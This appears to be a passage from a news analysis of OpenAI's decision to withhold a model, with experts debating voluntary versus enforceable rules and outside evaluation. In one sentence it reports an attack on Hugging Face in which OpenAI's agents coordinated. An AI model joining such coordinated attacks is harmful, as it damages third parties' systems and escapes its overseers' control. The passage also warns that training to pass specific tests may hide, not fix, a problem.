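Barez welcomed the refusal but argued that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI and health at the University of Sheffield, called the decision a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

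Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair about who bears the risk but less helpful for setting a threshold, because all brakes fail occasionally, and regulators can judge them only because someone measures how often. He also pointed out that agents in a group can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated, lends some support to this concern.

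Others think the restrictions go too far. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, who has a financial interest because he heads Nvidia, which sells the chips these models run on, dismissing warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, said that companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Some opponents of a slowdown fear that limits on research would let China overtake the United States. OpenAI made a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which is that a government that restricts a model without a published standard can, on very little evidence, deny useful tools to people, including those who defend computer systems.

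GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to Sacks's view, because OpenAI refused to release its own product. But OpenAI already had an adequate older model on sale. A developer without one, or with a rival about to launch, would find the same decision much harder, and the published record doesn't show what OpenAI would do in either situation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluation of frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed the idea. Evaluators would gain more from access to a model's reasoning, several weeks of testing and the results for withheld models than from a longer system card. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, but none of the decisions in the table were made under that power.
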